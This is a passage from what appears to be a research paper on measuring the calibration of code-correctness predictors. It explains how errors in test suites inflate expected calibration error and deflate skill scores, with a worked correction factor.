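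Some of the smaller calibration errors reported in the literature could come entirely from the tests. Spiess and colleagues found ECEs from 0.09 to 0.73 across coding tasks and definitions of correctness. The second predictor at the start of this section had an ECE of 0.07 against test results, even though its predictions matched the exact share of correct programs in every group. So an ECE of 0.09 is weak evidence that a predictor is miscalibrated about correctness, but 0.73 is strong evidence.

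Test errors also lower skill scores, but not enough to explain the scores near zero in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure*. If error rates are constant, a recalibrated predictor's skill score against test results is its score against correctness times J²s(1 − s)/(r(1 − r)), where s is the share of correct programs. This factor is 0.59 in the running example, so the highest measured scores, 0.01 to 0.02, would correspond to only about 0.02 to 0.03 against correctness.
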